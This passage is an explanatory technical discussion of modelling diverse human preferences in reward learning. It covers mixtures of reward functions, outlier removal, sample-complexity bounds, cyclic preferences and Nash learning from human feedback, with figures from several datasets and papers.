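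However, a mixture can beat the best single model without learning anything about the annotators. A reward function and its exact reverse, with equal weights, predict 50% on every pair. Their squared error is (p − 1/2)², and

$$(1-p)^2 - \left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac34 - p.$$

The even split therefore wins whenever the average majority is below 75%. The table applies this formula to the average majority in each dataset.

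| Dataset | Votes per pair | Average majority | Squared error of an even split, compared with the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 people | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 people on average | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 7.6 people on average | 84% | 0.09 higher |

The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are therefore better evidence that the mixtures learned something about preferences. MultiPref is the weakest case because the larger side averages only 63% of the votes, whereas it would average 69% if four annotators each chose by coin toss. The average may be this low because the two crowdworkers and two experts who judged each pair tended to disagree with each other, or because of how ties were treated.

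A single model that predicts fractions would be a stronger comparison. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to do this directly. With one training method, a judge built on Gemma-2-9B had an average squared error of 0.0764, which is a root-mean-square error of about 28 percentage points. That figure comes from different data, so it doesn't show which approach predicts better.

Having only a few votes per pair also limits how accurate any method can appear. If 63% of all annotators prefer a response, the fraction among four random annotators has a root-mean-square error of 24 percentage points, and even a perfect mixture would appear to have that error. This sampling noise adds the same expected squared error to every mixture, so it doesn't favour one over another.

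The experiment also checked whether the reward models in a mixture differ. Each model ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings were only weakly correlated, with the strongest correlations on Reddit TL;DR. The models therefore aren't copies of one another, but this doesn't show that each represents a group of people, because the training pushes later models to differ from earlier ones, and unreliable models would also produce weakly correlated rankings.

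### Removing extreme reward functions

A well-calibrated mixture could include a reward function that most people would find unacceptable. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* measures this with a *disagreement score*, Φ, the probability that the function disagrees with a random annotator on a random pair. If Φ_min is the lowest score any available function can achieve, a function is an outlier when

$$\Phi > \beta\,\Phi_{\min} + (\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

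The paper proves that, for any β of at least 2, the outliers in an ε-calibrated mixture have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1). A developer can remove them all using only the mixture, which leaves a root-mean-square error of at most √ε + 1/(β − 1).

In the proof, the distance between two functions is how often they disagree. Let D be the distance from the mixture's predicted fractions to the function closest to them. That function's average distance from the members of the mixture is also D, so members at least (β − 1)D away from it have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1). Every other member is within βD of the mixture's predictions. The √ε term accounts for the difference between those predictions and the annotators' fractions.

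For example, suppose 95% of people share one set of preferences and the other 5% hold the opposite preference on every pair. Two reward functions match this population exactly, so ε is 0. The majority's function has a disagreement score of 5%, and the minority's has 95%. With β = 11, any function with a score above 55% is an outlier, so the developer would remove the minority's function. The theorem limits the error to 10 percentage points, and the actual error is 5.

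Removing outliers can therefore mean removing a real minority. The score measures how unusual a function's preferences are, not how harmful they are.

The theorem guarantees little when people are deeply divided. On MultiPref, even the best function would disagree with about 37% of the votes. With β = 3, an outlier would have to disagree with more than 111% of them, which is impossible. With β = 2, outliers could exist, but the theorem only limits their total weight to 100%.

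### How much data the guarantee needs

A mixture could match the pairs in its training data and fail on new ones. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* limits this risk with a theorem that depends on the *VC dimension*, d. This is the largest number of pairs for which the available reward functions can produce every possible combination of choices. With N independently drawn pairs, every mixture of k functions has an observed error within

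$$\sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(eN/D)}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}, \qquad D = 20(d+1)k\ln\big(2(d+1)k\big)$$

of its expected value, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here D is a measure of the whole mixture's flexibility, and the expected value includes the error from having few votes per pair.

The theorem shows that larger mixtures and more flexible reward functions need more data, but its bound is far too loose to guide an experiment. For four linear reward functions with only ten features, guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.05 in squared error would take more than 30 million pairs, while MultiPref has 9,413. In practice, researchers have to test a mixture on held-out prompts to show that it generalizes.

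### What annotator data can test

If a dataset has one pair of responses per prompt and four votes per pair, four unrestricted reward functions can match every fraction exactly, just as five could in the earlier example with five annotators.

This works even if the votes are coin tosses, so a perfect match on the training data is no evidence about how people form preferences. With only one pair of responses per prompt, as in HelpSteer2, no fraction could be evidence against a mixture of rankings either.

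Held-out prompts provide a more informative test, because the reward functions have to predict fractions they weren't fitted to. Accurate predictions show that the text of the responses helps predict how annotators will split, but not that each annotator holds a consistent ranking, since a model without that assumption might predict the fractions equally well.

We can test whether a mixture of rankings reproduces annotator fractions only if annotators compare at least three responses to the same prompt and the compared pairs form a loop. MultiPref averages only about 1.8 pairs per prompt. PersonalLLM has all 28 pairs of eight responses for each training prompt, but its votes come from ten reward models, so an equal mixture of those models reproduces the vote fractions by construction.

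If the same people judge all three pairs and each has a consistent ranking, a mixture of rankings can always reproduce the table. A researcher who knows who cast each vote can check each person's votes for cycles, which is a stricter test than checking the combined table.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of human preferences between long answers, checks individual AI judges in this way. The rate of cyclic choices was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

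If different people judge each pair, four votes per pair are too few to test a single prompt. Even if the whole population splits evenly on all three pairs, four independent votes on each would violate one of the two triangle inequalities 15% of the time. A researcher would have to pool many prompts and check whether violations are more common than expected by chance.

### What could put a real table outside the polytope

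If different crowds judge different pairs, a mixture of rankings may be unable to reproduce the table even though every person is consistent. Suppose everyone in one crowd ranks the options abc, everyone in a second ranks them bca, and everyone in a third ranks them cab, the same three rankings as Jane's. If the first crowd compares a with b, the second b with c, and the third c with a, the result is a unanimous cycle, which no mixture can reproduce. Assigning annotators to pairs at random prevents this, apart from sampling error.

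Some annotators may be inconsistent themselves, although this often isn't enough. Consider the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a. Let A₃ be the share of annotators who agree with all three steps, A₁ the share who agree with only one, and A₀ the share who agree with none. Everyone else agrees with two, so the three fractions add up to

$$2 + A_3 - A_1 - 2A_0.$$

The table breaks the triangle inequality only if A₃ is greater than A₁ + 2A₀. If 15% of annotators have cyclic preferences in this direction, but another 15% have rankings that agree with only one step, a mixture of rankings can still reproduce the table.

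Annotators may also change their criteria from pair to pair, as Tversky expected of people choosing between gambles. Suppose response a is slightly more accurate than b, and b is slightly more accurate than c, but c has the best style and a the worst. Annotators who notice only large differences in accuracy would compare a with b, and b with c, by style, and choose b over a and c over b. Between a and c, they would notice the difference in accuracy and choose a, so they would all have the same cycle of preferences.

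The pair itself determines the criterion. This matters because if the criterion varied independently of the pair, annotators would be like Jane on different evenings, and a mixture of rankings could reproduce their choices.

### Fitting mixtures to many comparisons

An experiment can include far more options than most annotator datasets. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair in four wordings and both orders.

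Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley–Terry models, plus some chance of a random choice, and tested them on held-out pairs. The mixtures usually predicted these pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, and improved most on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

The *effective number of components* measures the size of each mixture. It is 1 if one component has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. It ranged from 1 to 4.9 across the language models and tasks. For human answers to the moral dilemmas, it was about 2.6, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest component tended to favor sparing children and pregnant women, and the second largest tended to favor sparing people with high-status jobs.

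Because these components are noisy, counting them doesn't give the number of strict rankings an exact match would need. A component also may not represent a set of values. In the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its components and 41st in the largest one, which looks more like confusion about a fact than a difference of opinion. Chawla and colleagues also note that noise correlated across comparisons could explain some of the apparent mixture.

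### A mixture or a general preference model?

A *general preference model* takes two responses and predicts the fraction of annotators who prefer the first, without giving either one a reward. The version in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calculates a score for each pair that changes sign when the responses are swapped. Such scores can represent cycles. For example, a model could treat three responses as arrows 120 degrees apart and give a positive score to whichever response is a third of a turn clockwise from the other. If the scores are large enough, the model predicts that each response beats the next almost unanimously, which no mixture of rankings can reproduce.

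A model of this kind that is flexible enough can fit any pairwise table, including those that different crowds or changing criteria would produce, so it is the safer choice for predicting votes. But it doesn't provide a set of coherent viewpoints, and a developer still has to decide which responses the language model should give when the majorities form a cycle.

*Nash learning from human feedback* treats learning from preferences as a game between two language models, each rewarded when people prefer its response to the other's. In the simplest case, with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for drifting from the original model, the solution is a *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other distribution.

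Nash learning and a mixture can treat the same population very differently. Suppose 45% of people rank three options abc, 30% rank them bca and 25% rank them cab. The majority preferences then form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a.

| Response | People who rank it first | Probability in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| a | 45% | 50% |
| b | 30% | 10% |
| c | 25% | 40% |

The responses could match the first column if a developer trained one language model on each group's reward function and sampled a model according to the groups' weights. In the maximal lottery, b appears only 10% of the time, because 70% of people prefer a to b.

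The maximal lottery and the mixture differ more when one response beats all the others. If 60% of people rank the responses abc and 40% rank them cba, the maximal lottery always gives a, while the mixture could give c 40% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability that some response beats all the others approaches zero as the list grows, so Nash learning would usually produce several different responses. Such a winner is much more likely when the list is short or the responses differ clearly in quality.

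Nash learning has an advantage if the goal is to give people high rewards on average. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry formula and contribute one comparison each. When reward gaps strongly influence these annotators' choices, maximal lotteries have nearly the best worst-case guarantee that any method can achieve from such data. Standard training with a single reward model has a worst-case ratio of best possible to achieved average reward that is at least about twice as large.
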